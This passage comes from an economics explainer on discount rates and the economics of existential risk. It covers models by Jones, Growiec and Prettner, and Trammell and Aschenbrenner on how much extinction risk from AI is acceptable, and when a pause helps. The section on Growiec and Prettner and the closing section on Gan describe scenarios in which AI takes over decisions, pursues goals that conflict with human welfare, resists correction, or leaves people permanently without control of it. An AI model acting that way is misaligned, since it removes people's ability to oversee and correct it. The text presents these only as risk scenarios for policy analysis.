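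Their method works less well for deaths in a much richer future. They keep s fixed, so the value of a life rises only in proportion to income, which is too slow to offset the growth term at η = 2. With 2% growth, a death in 50 years then counts as a 63% smaller loss of utility than a death today, even with no time preference. Correcting this would increase the amount people should pay to prevent pandemics.

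However, Martin and Pindyck cite estimates that the value of life rises by only 0.5% to 0.6% for each 1% rise in income, compared with 2.2% in the running example. Gollier cites a figure close to 1%. Martin and Pindyck also report that Louis Kaplow found such low estimates to be inconsistent with η above 1. An analyst who accepts the 0.5% estimate and keeps η = 2 would discount future deaths at about 3% a year because of growth alone.

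It would be more consistent to change η as well. If v is 6 today and the value of a life-year rises by only 0.5% for each 1% of income, η must be about one-third, and at 2% growth the growth term is 0.7% a year. The value of a life-year initially rises by 1% a year, which slightly more than offsets the growth term. The low estimates are therefore a reason to doubt that η is as high as 2, but not a reason to discount deaths because of growth. A lower η would raise the present value of lost income.

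## Compare whole futures when the risky technology produces the growth

The Ramsey rule applies only when the growth path is given. Deciding whether to adopt a technology that could make the economy grow five times as fast, but could also kill everyone, means choosing the growth path. The discount rate depends on which path is chosen, so it cannot be an input to the decision.

Economists mostly discuss this problem with artificial intelligence in mind. In a talk, Jones (2023) pointed out that long-run growth is very difficult to raise above 2% a year in standard models, and that electricity, semiconductors and the internet did not raise it above that rate. AI might, if it takes over some tasks and lets people concentrate on new ideas. He contrasted AI with nuclear technology because AI combines a risk of extinction with enormous potential benefits.

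Suppose ρ = 2%, η = 2 and the population is constant. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and the Ramsey rate is 6%. With AI, consumption grows at 10% and the rate is 22%. If nothing goes wrong, the extra consumption from AI has infinite value when discounted at 6%, because it grows faster than 6% a year. Discounted at 22%, it is worth 3.3 years of today's consumption. The true welfare gain, derived below, is worth 16.7 years of today's consumption.

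Each rate is correct for a small amount of consumption on its own path. The 6% rate values every extra unit as if people were still as poor as they would be without AI, and the 22% rate as if they were already as rich as AI would make them. (With η = 2, the midpoint of 14% happens to give 16.7, but with η = 3 the midpoint gives a figure about a quarter too low, and no midpoint puts a correct price on extinction.)

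The analyst should therefore calculate total welfare in each possible future, multiply it by that future's probability, and compare the sums with and without the technology. Only ρ, η and the value of life enter this calculation. Once society has chosen a path, the Ramsey rate for that path is again the right one for small projects such as flood barriers.

### How long to run a dangerous technology

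Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks under what conditions society should continue its rapid progress in AI and under what conditions it should stop. The working paper of 2023, in which Jones first answered the question, contains two models. (He writes γ for η, and δ for both the yearly hazard and the one-time probability.)

In the simpler model, people choose the number of years, T, for which they run an AI that raises growth to g and carries an extinction hazard h. To keep the problem static, Jones makes everything happen at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−hT), and the survivors immediately get the higher consumption c_0 e^(gT) and keep it for ever. With N people, expected welfare is

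e^(−hT) × N u(c_0 e^(gT)) / ρ.

One more year of AI raises consumption by the fraction g. It also brings a probability h of losing everything, and each lost year is worth v(c) years of consumption. People should continue as long as h × v(c) is below g, and stop when

v(c) = g / h.

Neither N nor ρ appears in this condition because both multiply all of expected welfare. A patient society would therefore run the AI for as long as an impatient one.

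Jones assumes growth of 10% and today's v of 6, and tries hazards of 1% and 2%.

| η | Consumption at the best stopping point, h = 1% | Years of AI, h = 1% | Total extinction risk, h = 1% | Years of AI, h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 times today's | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

At h = 1%, people should stop when v reaches 10. With log utility (η = 1), v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold first, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction on the way. Utility rises from 6 to 10 if people survive, but the chance of survival is 67%, so expected utility rises only from 6 to 6.7. With η = 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 after consumption has risen by 57%.

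At h = 2%, g/h is 5, which is already below today's v, so people should never switch the AI on. With log utility, the acceptable total risk falls from a third to zero as the hazard rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

Jones adds that poor people would accept more risk than rich people, because their v is lower. With η = 2, somebody who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would tolerate a hazard of up to 4% a year for 10% growth. Somebody who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would tolerate less than 0.8%. A planner who uses average consumption would set a limit that is too low for the first person and too high for the second.

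### The highest acceptable one-time risk

In Jones's second model, consumption grows over time. Adopting AI carries an immediate, one-time extinction probability p, but makes growth permanently faster if people survive. With a birth rate b and a death rate m, the population grows at b − m, and the planner discounts the average person's welfare in each future year at ρ − b + m. Jones sets both ρ − b and m at 1%, so this discount rate is 2%. If births just replace deaths, ρ itself is 2%.

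With η = 2, a person's utility is 7 − 1/c, and total welfare per person is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) (7 − e^(−gt)) dt = 7/ρ − 1/(ρ + g).

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone had infinite consumption from the start. The second is the shortfall from that ceiling, which shrinks as growth rises. Since extinction has a value of zero, adopting AI raises expected welfare if (1 − p) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it. The highest acceptable risk, or cutoff, is therefore

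p* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI).

| | Ceiling | Shortfall | Welfare | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, g = 2% | 350 | 25 | 325 | |
| With AI, g = 10% | 350 | 8.3 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| With AI, infinite consumption | 350 | 0 | 350 | 7.1% |

The last row is Jones's version of an economic singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. It raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because today's American already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7. For any η above 1, the cutoff for infinite consumption is

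p* = 1/[1 + (η − 1)v] × 1/[1 + (η − 1)g/ρ],

where g is growth without AI. The first factor is the gap between today's utility and the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. The second is the part of that gap which ordinary growth would leave open, after discounting. In the example they are one-seventh and one-half. However impatient the planner is, the cutoff can never exceed one-seventh, or 14.3%.

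Jones's results for other values of η are as follows. The last column lowers the discounting of total welfare from 2% to 0.55%.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lower discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

Discounting the future less reduces the acceptable risk, because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway. AI makes this happen sooner, which has limited value. With η = 2 and no discounting, growing at 10% instead of 2% forever is worth 40 years of today's consumption per person, or less than seven years of life at today's v of 6. Extinction would eliminate all future years of life. With the economists' median ρ of 0.5% and a constant population, the cutoff for 10% growth is 2.2%, and with ρ = 0.1% it is 0.5% (our arithmetic). An extinction hazard from other sources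 adds to ρ and raises the cutoff in the same way.

Time preference had no effect in the static model because the economy stopped growing once the AI stopped running. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, a forum post that summarises and extends the paper, adds 2% growth to that model in the years without AI. With nearly logarithmic utility, a hazard of 1% and AI growth of 10%, this cuts the optimal length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

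### What happens if extinction is priced as lost consumption

Instead of comparing welfare, an official might copy the method of an ordinary appraisal, counting extinction as the loss of all future consumption and discounting that loss at the Ramsey rate. If consumption grows at g and the rate is ρ + 2g, the present value of the loss is 1/(ρ + g) times current annual consumption (our calculation).

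| | Growth of 2% | Growth of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey rate | 6% | 22% |
| Extinction priced as lost consumption | 25 years | 8.3 years |
| Welfare that extinction would destroy | 325 years | 341.7 years |

Faster growth makes extinction slightly worse, because richer people have somewhat more to lose. The official's method wrongly shows faster growth reducing the calculated loss from extinction by two-thirds.

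The official's figures, 25 and 8.3, match the shortfalls in the earlier table. With η = 2, a person's consumption multiplied by its marginal utility is 1/c, which is also the gap between that person's utility and the ceiling. The method therefore measures how much utility people still lack, which shrinks as they get richer.

The mistake is large enough to reverse the decision. Faster growth is worth 16.7 years of consumption to those who survive. If extinction is counted as a loss of only 8.3 years, the gain is twice the loss, and the official should adopt the AI even if it were certain to kill everyone. Using the lower discount rate of the slow path does not fix the problem, because the official would still accept a risk of up to 67%.

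### Longer lives

AI that speeds up research might also cure diseases. Jones repeats his calculations assuming that AI halves mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lower discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 57.2% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 29.0% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 26.5% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

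For η = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29% if the technology also halves mortality. Extra consumption adds less and less utility to an already comfortable life, but another year of life adds a whole year of utility. Jones says mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Halving mortality with growth still at 2% would by itself justify a risk of about 26%, so most of the increase does not depend on faster growth.

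Lower discounting now has the opposite effect, raising the cutoff for infinite consumption from 30% to 91%. In the model, halving m lowers the rate at which the planner discounts total welfare by half a percentage point. Cutting that rate from 2% to 1.5% makes the future a third larger, but cutting it from 0.55% to 0.05% makes the future 11 times as large. A planner will accept an extinction risk of up to 10/11, or about 91%, for a future 11 times as large.

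This result depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant. Every generation of longer-lived people therefore has more children in total than the last, and the population grows half a percentage point faster for ever. After 1,000 years it is about 148 times as large as it would have been. The planner who accepts a 91% risk does so mainly to gain these additional people.

Jones anticipates the objection and tests it with a different example, in which the same number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed time. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population once, and a planner with no time preference would accept a risk of up to 50%. He concludes that the constant birth rate is not important, but it greatly affects the maximum acceptable risk. A third possibility is that people who live for 200 years have fewer children. The next table shows our calculations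 for η = 2 and infinite consumption, starting from a constant population.

| What happens to births when AI halves mortality | Cutoff at ρ = 2% | Cutoff at ρ = 0.55% |
|---|---|---|
| The birth rate stays the same, and the population grows for ever | 30% | 91% |
| The number of births stays the same, and the population eventually doubles | 23% | 34% |
| Births fall, and the population stays the same | 7% | 3% |

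In the last row, the planner adds up everyone's welfare, and so is indifferent between one life of 200 years and two successive lives of 100. Longer lives therefore add nothing, and the cutoff is the same as without medical progress. As in the "Paradox of Doom" of Growiec and Prettner (2025), births can at least partly make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. An individual can therefore measure mortality and extinction risk in the same units, but a society that replaces its members cannot.

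harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, also finds it odd that AI should change the death rate but not the birth rate. The post lets AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year and compares four ways of valuing population, which give cutoffs of 30% for Jones's original model, 52% when welfare is proportional to population, 36% when it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% when additional people count for even less. The logarithmic figure is doubtful. It sets today's population to 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the model gives humanity's present size the same value as extinction. With eight billion people and ρ = 3%, the faster population growth would justify a risk of only about 1.4% by itself.

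The published version of Jones's paper avoids much of this problem. According to the forum post on the paper, this version adds up the lifetime welfare of everyone born, and separates the rate at which individuals discount their own later years from the rate at which society discounts later generations. If individuals discount at 1% a year, halving mortality lowers the total rate at which they discount their own future from 2% to 1.5%, which makes each life worth a third more and gives a cutoff of 25%. The social rate changes the combined value of all generations by the same proportion with and without AI, so it doesn't affect the cutoff. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, likewise summarises the published results as a 25% cutoff that holds even if the social discount rate falls to zero. It would therefore be wrong to quote the 91% as the paper's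 conclusion about patience.

The 25% is close to what people alive today might choose for themselves. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares them to a patient who may die on the operating table but will gain many years in better health if the surgery works. The paper finds that individual life expectancy is plausibly higher if superintelligent AI arrives reasonably soon. If only life expectancy matters, anyone whose remaining years would double should accept a risk of up to 50%. Someone who also counts future generations, and expects the population to stay about the same size, should accept far less. The appraisal has to report these two answers separately because no choice of ρ will reconcile them.

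### Scenarios of doom and abundance

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply the same method to a wider range of futures. P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently deprives people of control over their future. In their chain of events, transformative AI, which outperforms people at every economically valuable task, must first arrive and take over the important decisions. Doom follows if its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, or if they are compatible with it at first but nobody can correct them when circumstances change.

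In their model, the economy grows at 1.75% a year without an AI takeover. After a takeover, people no longer slow production, and growth could reach 20–30%. The takeover produces both the growth and the danger. They use "cornucopia" for the good outcome, in which AI keeps pursuing human welfare.

The probability of doom alone is not enough to judge such a gamble, and two people who agree on it could reasonably disagree about whether to build the AI. In one of the paper's invented examples, every link in the chain has a 50% chance, which gives a 19% chance of doom and only a 6% chance of cornucopia. In another, the chance of doom is 15% and the chance of cornucopia is 65%.

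Growiec and Prettner repeat each calculation for values of ρ from 0.2% to 5%. They note that one can subtract steady population growth from ρ and add a constant extinction hazard from other sources, as long as AI changes neither. They also suggest that if people give extinction more weight than its probability warrants, this adds to ρ. That is reasonable if people overestimate a danger they would face with or without AI, but wrong if they think extinction is especially bad, because a higher ρ lowers the value of the future that extinction would destroy.

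For a risk that people face immediately, with 30% growth if they survive, the highest acceptable probabilities are as follows.

| η | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

Their preferred case is η = 1.5 and ρ = 3%, with a cutoff of 0.28%. (One passage in the paper mistakenly gives 0.0028%.) Their claim that more patient people would accept more risk holds consistently in their results only when η is 1 or less. At η = 1.5 and η = 2, lowering ρ from 3% to 0.2% reduces the acceptable risk, for the same reason as in Jones's model.

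The discount rate matters much more if extinction comes later. In another scenario, AI is certain to end humanity after a fixed number of years, and the planner accepts the growth only if that period is long enough. With η = 1.5 and 30% growth, the minimum is 118 years at ρ = 5%, 196 years at 3%, 613 years at 1%, and 3,567 years at 0.2%. The growth rate has little influence. Raising it from 5% to 40% at ρ = 3% only shortens the minimum from 228 years to 194. If the hazard instead keeps rising with consumption and nothing reduces it, the planner in the preferred case would never build the AI.

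### Why the two papers' cutoffs differ

With η = 2, Jones's cutoff is a few per cent, while Growiec and Prettner's is about a thousandth of one per cent. The difference comes from where Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero, not from growth or ρ. They set it to zero at a consumption level of 1, which they interpret as subsistence, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 on this scale. If that represents $40,000 a year, subsistence is less than a dollar a year. More consumption could then add almost nothing compared with the value of being alive at today's standard.

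The table below (our arithmetic) shows the value of a life-year that their assumptions imply, and the cutoffs we get by using Jones's v of 6 while keeping their growth rates and ρ = 3%.

| η | Implied value of a life-year, in years of consumption | Their cutoff | Cutoff with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

At consumption of $40,000 a year, valuing a year of life at 430 years of consumption makes it worth about $17 million, and valuing it at 47,000 years makes it worth nearly $2 billion. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000. The paper's conclusion that AI must be almost perfectly safe therefore depends largely on the level of consumption at which it sets utility to zero.

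With v = 6, η = 1.5 and ρ = 3%, the planner would even accept certain extinction after 63 years. That is a good reason to reject ρ = 3% for this kind of decision. At ρ = 0.5%, the planner would accept certain extinction only after about 500 years, and the cutoff for an immediate risk falls from 16% to 8%.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people would pay for safety. With log utility, ρ = 3% and 30% growth, a planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sounds impossible, but at 30% growth consumption rises eightfold in about seven years. Giving up seven-eighths of it for ever is the same as starting the boom seven years later. Expressed as a share of consumption, the figure reveals as much about the assumed growth as about the value of safety. (How much safety money can buy is a separate question.)

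### Does welfare have a ceiling?

Jones's low cutoffs depend on η being above 1, which puts a ceiling on utility. When η is 1 or less, infinite consumption gives infinite utility, and a planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1. However, Martin and Pindyck cite low estimates of how much the value of life rises with income, which would imply an η of about one-third. With that η and ρ = 2%, permanent growth of 10% produces infinite welfare, so the planner would accept almost any risk even without a singularity.

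Such a result reflects extrapolation more than how much people value wealth. The estimates come from people whose incomes differ by a factor of perhaps 50, while 10% growth multiplies consumption by 22,000 in one century. Physical limits would also stop consumption from growing at some point. With log utility and ρ = 0.1%, the cutoff for 10% growth is 75% if growth continues forever. If consumption can never exceed 100 times today's level, the cutoff is 3.7%, because ordinary growth would reach the same limit after 230 years. For a patient planner, any limit on welfare has much the same effect, whether it comes from people's capacity to enjoy consumption or from the resources available.

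The ceiling itself could rise, however. The forum post on Jones's paper reports the economist Philip Trammell's argument that unlimited wealth buys a better life today than it did 1,000 years ago, because there are new medicines, foods and devices to spend it on. With η = 2, ρ = 2% and 10% growth, if AI immediately raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 17%, a much bigger change than infinite consumption would make.

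The objection is strongest if only AI could lead to these inventions. If ordinary research would raise the ceiling by the same amount 50 years later, the cutoff is 12%. The difference is far greater for patient people. At ρ = 0.1%, the cutoff falls from 13% if only AI can raise the ceiling to 1.1% if ordinary research does so 50 years later. Anyone who defends a large gamble on these grounds should explain why people could not get the same benefits more slowly and safely.

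### Invented risks and missing options

Jones calls his hazards of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and switching from one to the other changes the static model's whole recommendation. His second model doesn't require an estimate of the risk, since it produces a cutoff that people can compare with their own estimate. The cutoff helps only people whose estimates are clearly above or below it. Growiec and Prettner list published guesses for p(doom) that range from below 0.01% to above 95%, so experts fall on both sides of a 4.9% cutoff.

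Uncertainty about a one-time risk is easy to handle. Expected welfare falls in proportion to p, so someone who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% can use the average, about 10%. This would be wrong for a yearly hazard that lasts for centuries. The growth forecast needs more care, because Jones thinks the AI most capable of transforming living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous. An analyst who takes an optimistic growth forecast from one source and a reassuring risk estimate from another may be describing a technology that nobody expects.

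Both of Jones's models also leave out ways of making AI safer. He acknowledges that spending on safety could lower the risk, and that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further and apply the cutoff then. A risk below the cutoff is therefore not enough reason to adopt AI today. In the hand calculation, adopting AI now at p = 4% gives expected welfare of 328, compared with 325 from never adopting it. But if waiting ten years would lower p to 2%, waiting gives expected welfare of 330.6.

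## Account for how growth changes the risk over time

The previous section treated a dangerous technology as a gamble with fixed odds, but growth can change the danger from year to year. New technology may bring weapons and accidents, or vaccines and safeguards, and richer societies can spend more on safety. The extinction hazard, h, can therefore rise or fall as the economy grows. Since h is part of the discount rate, an analyst who changes the growth forecast has to change h as well.

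### Having a technology and developing it

Nuclear weapons could start a catastrophic war in any year they exist. An experiment with an unknown virus is dangerous to carry out, but the danger ends once the experiment has been completed safely. Economists call the first kind of danger "state risk" and the second "transition risk", a distinction that goes back to Bostrom.

Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that when technology progresses more slowly, the same advances take longer, so people spend more time exposed to state risk, while the transition risk of each advance stays the same. A pause stops transition risk while it lasts, but state risk continues.

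### Adding up the hazard over all time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with state risk alone. They add up the hazard over all future years to get cumulative risk, X, which is the area under a graph of h against time:

X = ∫ h_t dt, from t = 0 onwards.

The chance that humanity is never destroyed is e^(−X). If h stays at 1% a year forever, X is infinite and the chance is zero. If h starts at 1% and falls by 2% a year (to 0.98%, then 0.96%), X is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 and the chance is 61%. If h falls by 4% a year, X is 0.25 and the chance is 78%. The next table shows our calculations of the probability of surviving to various dates.

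| Years from now | h stays at 1% | h falls 2% a year | h falls 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 73% | 81% |
| 100 | 37% | 65% | 78% |
| 200 | 14% | 61% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 78% |
| No end date | 0% | 61% | 78% |

When cumulative risk is finite, the survival factor levels off above zero. In the middle column, an analyst should multiply a benefit in either 500 or 5,000 years by 0.61 to allow for extinction. Applying today's 1% hazard to every year would give a factor of 0.007 at 500 years, about 90 times too small. The hazard's contribution to the yearly discount rate falls from 1 percentage point today to 0.14 points a century from now.

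When growth changes the hazard rate h, the future is no longer worth 1/(ρ + h) years of present welfare. With ρ = 0.5% and h starting at 1%, the future is worth 67 years if h stays constant, 135 if it falls by 2% a year, and 160 if it falls by 4%. With ρ = 0, its value is infinite in the last two cases, because a civilization that survives the early danger lasts forever. Natural disasters would make the value finite, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave them out. They cite an estimate that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 a year. At exactly that rate, with ρ = 0, the future in the 2% case would be worth about 530,000 years.

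### Why faster progress can reduce the total

Suppose now that h depends only on the level of technology, A. The risk that people face at each level is the hazard there multiplied by the time they spend there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add up the risk over levels of technology instead of years:

X = ∫ h(A) / Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the amount of new technology that people add each year. Faster progress raises Ȧ, which shortens the time at each level and lowers the total.

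The worked case fits this formula if h is inversely proportional to A. When technology grows at 2% a year, the hazard falls by 2% a year. Doubling growth to 4% halves the time spent at each level of technology, so X falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the probability of lasting survival rises from 61% to 78%.

The result also holds if the hazard rises before it falls. Suppose h is 0.5% today, climbs to 1% by the time technology has doubled, and then falls in inverse proportion to technology. The chance of lasting survival is 47% with 2% growth and 69% with 4% growth. However, the faster growth raises the chance of extinction in the first 17 years from 10% to 12%, so somebody who cared only about those years would want slower growth.

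If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration cannot change that. A permanent acceleration sometimes can, by making X finite. For example, if h is inversely proportional to A, X is infinite when technology grows by the same amount each year, because the hazard falls too slowly, but finite when technology grows by the same percentage each year. Permanent stagnation always leads to catastrophe in this model, because it freezes h at some positive level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might have been lower then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

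By contrast, a boom that later reverses raises the level of technology for a time without bringing the safer future any closer. Such a boom adds to the total risk while the hazard is still rising with technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge two weaknesses in the argument so far. It gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safe, and it assumes that everything affecting the hazard, including the safeguards, speeds up together.

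### Why a richer society would give up more for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner address the first weakness by adding a planner who can buy safety. Technology sets the most that people could consume, A. They keep a share k of it and give up the rest to reduce risk, either by paying for safeguards or by doing without dangerous products. Consumption is therefore kA, and the hazard is

h = B A^α k^ε,

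where B is a constant. The model needs three conditions:

- α > 0, so that better technology makes the world more dangerous if k stays the same. This concedes the pessimists' view of history.
- ε > α, so that a society can make itself safer without consuming less than before, by spending all its additional output on safety.
- ε > 1, so that each further sacrifice reduces the hazard by less than the one before.

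Giving up 1% of consumption lowers the hazard by about ε per cent. Let V be the value of humanity's whole future, measured in years of current consumption. The planner should keep making sacrifices until the last one costs as much as it saves, which happens when

h = 1 / (εV).

This rearranges Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition. While people are poor, the hazard is below this level even if they make no sacrifice, so the planner keeps all of A and h rises with technology. As people get richer, V rises, and the planner eventually starts to lower the hazard.

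The running example (η = 2 and 2% consumption growth) shows how strong this effect is. We calculated the figures below for ε = 2, ignoring the small reduction in V from the remaining hazard.

| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | V at ρ = 2% | Hazard the planner accepts | V at ρ = 0.5% | Hazard the planner accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 325 years | 0.15% | 1,360 years | 0.037% |
| 2 | 675 years | 0.074% | 2,760 years | 0.018% |
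| 4 | 1,375 years | 0.036% | 5,560 years | 0.009% |
| 10 | 3,475 years | 0.014% | 13,960 years | 0.0036% |

When consumption doubles, utility hardly rises, but an extra 1% of consumption adds only half as much utility as before. People will therefore give up about twice as many years' worth of consumption to protect the same future, whatever the value of ρ.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall in h an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the environmental version, in which pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. They also find a second benefit of growth. A planner who expects faster growth values the future more, and so is more careful before the growth arrives. This effect is small in the running example, where raising future growth from 2% to 10% increases V by only 5%.

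The result depends on η. If η is above 1, the hazard eventually falls by a steady percentage each year and cumulative risk is finite. If η = 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. If η is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level, and catastrophe is certain even under the best policy. Suppose η is one-third, the low value discussed earlier. With ρ = 2%, α = 1, ε = 2 and technology growth of 2%, the planner would accept a permanent hazard of 0.67% a year, and humanity could expect to last about 150 more years. If the hazard starts below its permanent level, faster growth can shorten humanity's expected life by bringing the hazard to that level sooner.

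### What the long decline costs

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with ρ = 2%, η = 1.5, g = 2%, α = 1 and ε = 2. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible. They set today's hazard at 0.1% a year, and it rises for about 25 more years before it starts to fall. From today, the chance of lasting survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years with a hazard slightly above 0.1%.

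In the long run, h declines by only 0.4% a year. We estimate that a century after the peak, the planner would be giving up roughly 70% of what the economy could produce to keep h falling. Consumption would have about doubled over that century, while technology would have risen sevenfold.

This also affects the discount rate for ordinary projects, because the g in the Ramsey rule is the growth of consumption. In the simulation, technology always grows at 2% a year, but consumption growth falls from 2% to 0.8% in the long run, so the growth term falls from 3% to 1.2%. An analyst who combines this model's falling hazard with 2% consumption growth counts the benefit of the safety policy but leaves out the slower consumption growth it causes.

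### Whose ρ sets the hazard

A more patient planner starts spending on safety earlier and accepts a lower hazard. At any given level of technology, halving the rate of time preference, ρ, in the simulation would eventually make the hazard about 43% lower. The hazard's long-run rate of decline would not change, because that depends on growth, η and the two exponents. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that a permanent proportional rise in technology affects policy in much the same way as a proportional fall in ρ, so getting richer can partly substitute for becoming more patient.

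An appraisal can therefore use two values of ρ. One is the analyst's own judgement about how much later welfare counts. The other is used to forecast h, and reflects how much the governments that will make safety policy discount later welfare. An analyst who favours ρ = 0 should not assume that future ministers will share that view and reduce the hazard accordingly.

### When speed makes no difference, or adds risk

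In Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model, the risk comes from developing technologies. Suppose there are 100 dangerous discoveries left to make, each with a 0.5% chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving them all is 61%, whether people make them over 50 years or over 500. Slowing down would only postpone the remaining danger. People would have to stop making these discoveries for good to avoid it.

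Even here, people can change the odds by choosing what to invent. In Jones's model, as described in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), inventors choose between conventional and safety technology. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the best policy in that model makes catastrophe avoidable if η is at least 1. The speed of growth then also affects risk indirectly, since the prospect of a richer future gives people more reason to be careful.

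Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in slides on *Existential Risk and Growth*, cover a range of cases with a hazard of

h = f(A) Ȧ^ζ,

where f(A) is the danger of the discoveries available at level A, and ζ measures how the hazard responds to speed. For a given policy, doubling the speed of progress multiplies the total transition risk by 2^(ζ−1). Jones's model has ζ = 1, so the total stays the same. If ζ = 0.5, it falls by 29%. If ζ = 2, it doubles, because experiments that people run at the same time are more dangerous than the same experiments in sequence. One reason might be that they have less time to learn from each result.

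Most dangerous technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. Suppose that at today's speed, state risk adds 0.5 to X, and transition risk with ζ = 2 adds 0.1. If society multiplies its speed by m, the total becomes

X = 0.5/m + 0.1m.

Total risk is lowest when progress is about 2.2 times as fast as today. If the two amounts are swapped, it is lowest at about 45% of today's speed. Stopping progress is worst in both cases, because people would face state risk for ever.

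*2PM's Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes the December 2025 revision of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, in which the growth rate that minimises risk "remains positive" if there is any state risk, even if transition risk makes it finite. 2PM concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes civilisation less safe. That does not follow, because a positive growth rate can still be well below the present one, as in the second version of the example.

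The paper's claims have changed with each version. Aschenbrenner wrote the first alone in 2020 and argued that faster growth would raise risk initially but improve humanity's chances in the long run. He added that catastrophe might be unavoidable if a larger economy made the world much more dangerous and the returns to research diminished quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more confident in the 2024 version. They call the trade-off between growth and survival "typically illusory" and say that concern for long-term survival should typically lead people to speed up technology.

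The revision, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), instead considers which growth rate minimises risk. According to its abstract, this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high", and people have to choose between consumption and safety only when growth is above it. This is easier to defend than a general case for acceleration, but it only helps a government that knows whether its economy is growing faster or slower than that rate.

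### When delay helps

Faster technological growth is also more dangerous if safeguards improve at a rate that doesn't depend on it. Suppose institutions, treaties and safety research reduce the hazard by 4% a year, while each 1% of technological growth raises it by 1%. If h starts at 1%, the results we calculate are the reverse of those in the earlier case.

| Technology growth | Change in h each year | Chance of lasting survival |
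|---|---|---|
| 0% | −4% | 78% |
| 2% | −2% | 61% |
| 3% | −1% | 37% |
| 4% or more | None, or a rise | 0% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner include a similar counterexample, in which accelerating technology while safety follows a fixed path reduces the chance of survival to zero. They prefer to assume that policy responds to technology. Some safeguards clearly do, since laboratories can't test a machine before it is built. Others, such as international agreements, may take years to negotiate no matter how fast technology advances.

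Between these extremes, the value of a delay depends on what people do with it. At a state hazard of h = 1%, a one-year pause adds about 0.01 to cumulative risk. If the remaining risk after the pause would otherwise be 0.5, the pause is worthwhile when a year of safety work cuts that risk by more than 2%. In the example with 2% growth, a year's progress on safeguards cuts it by about 4%, so the pause lowers the total from 0.50 to 0.49. If the state hazard were 3%, the same pause would raise the total to about 0.51.

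Gan studies this trade-off for an AI company over the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In Gan's main alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late needs an eighth of its computing power to follow that path, instead of half. It can use the difference for more safety research.

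If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both a monthly limit on risk and a 12-month limit on delay, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. But Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is too unproductive, no plan can meet both limits. Another proposal Gan discusses, a pause in which all the computing power serves customers, would leave none for safety research while people continued to face state risk.

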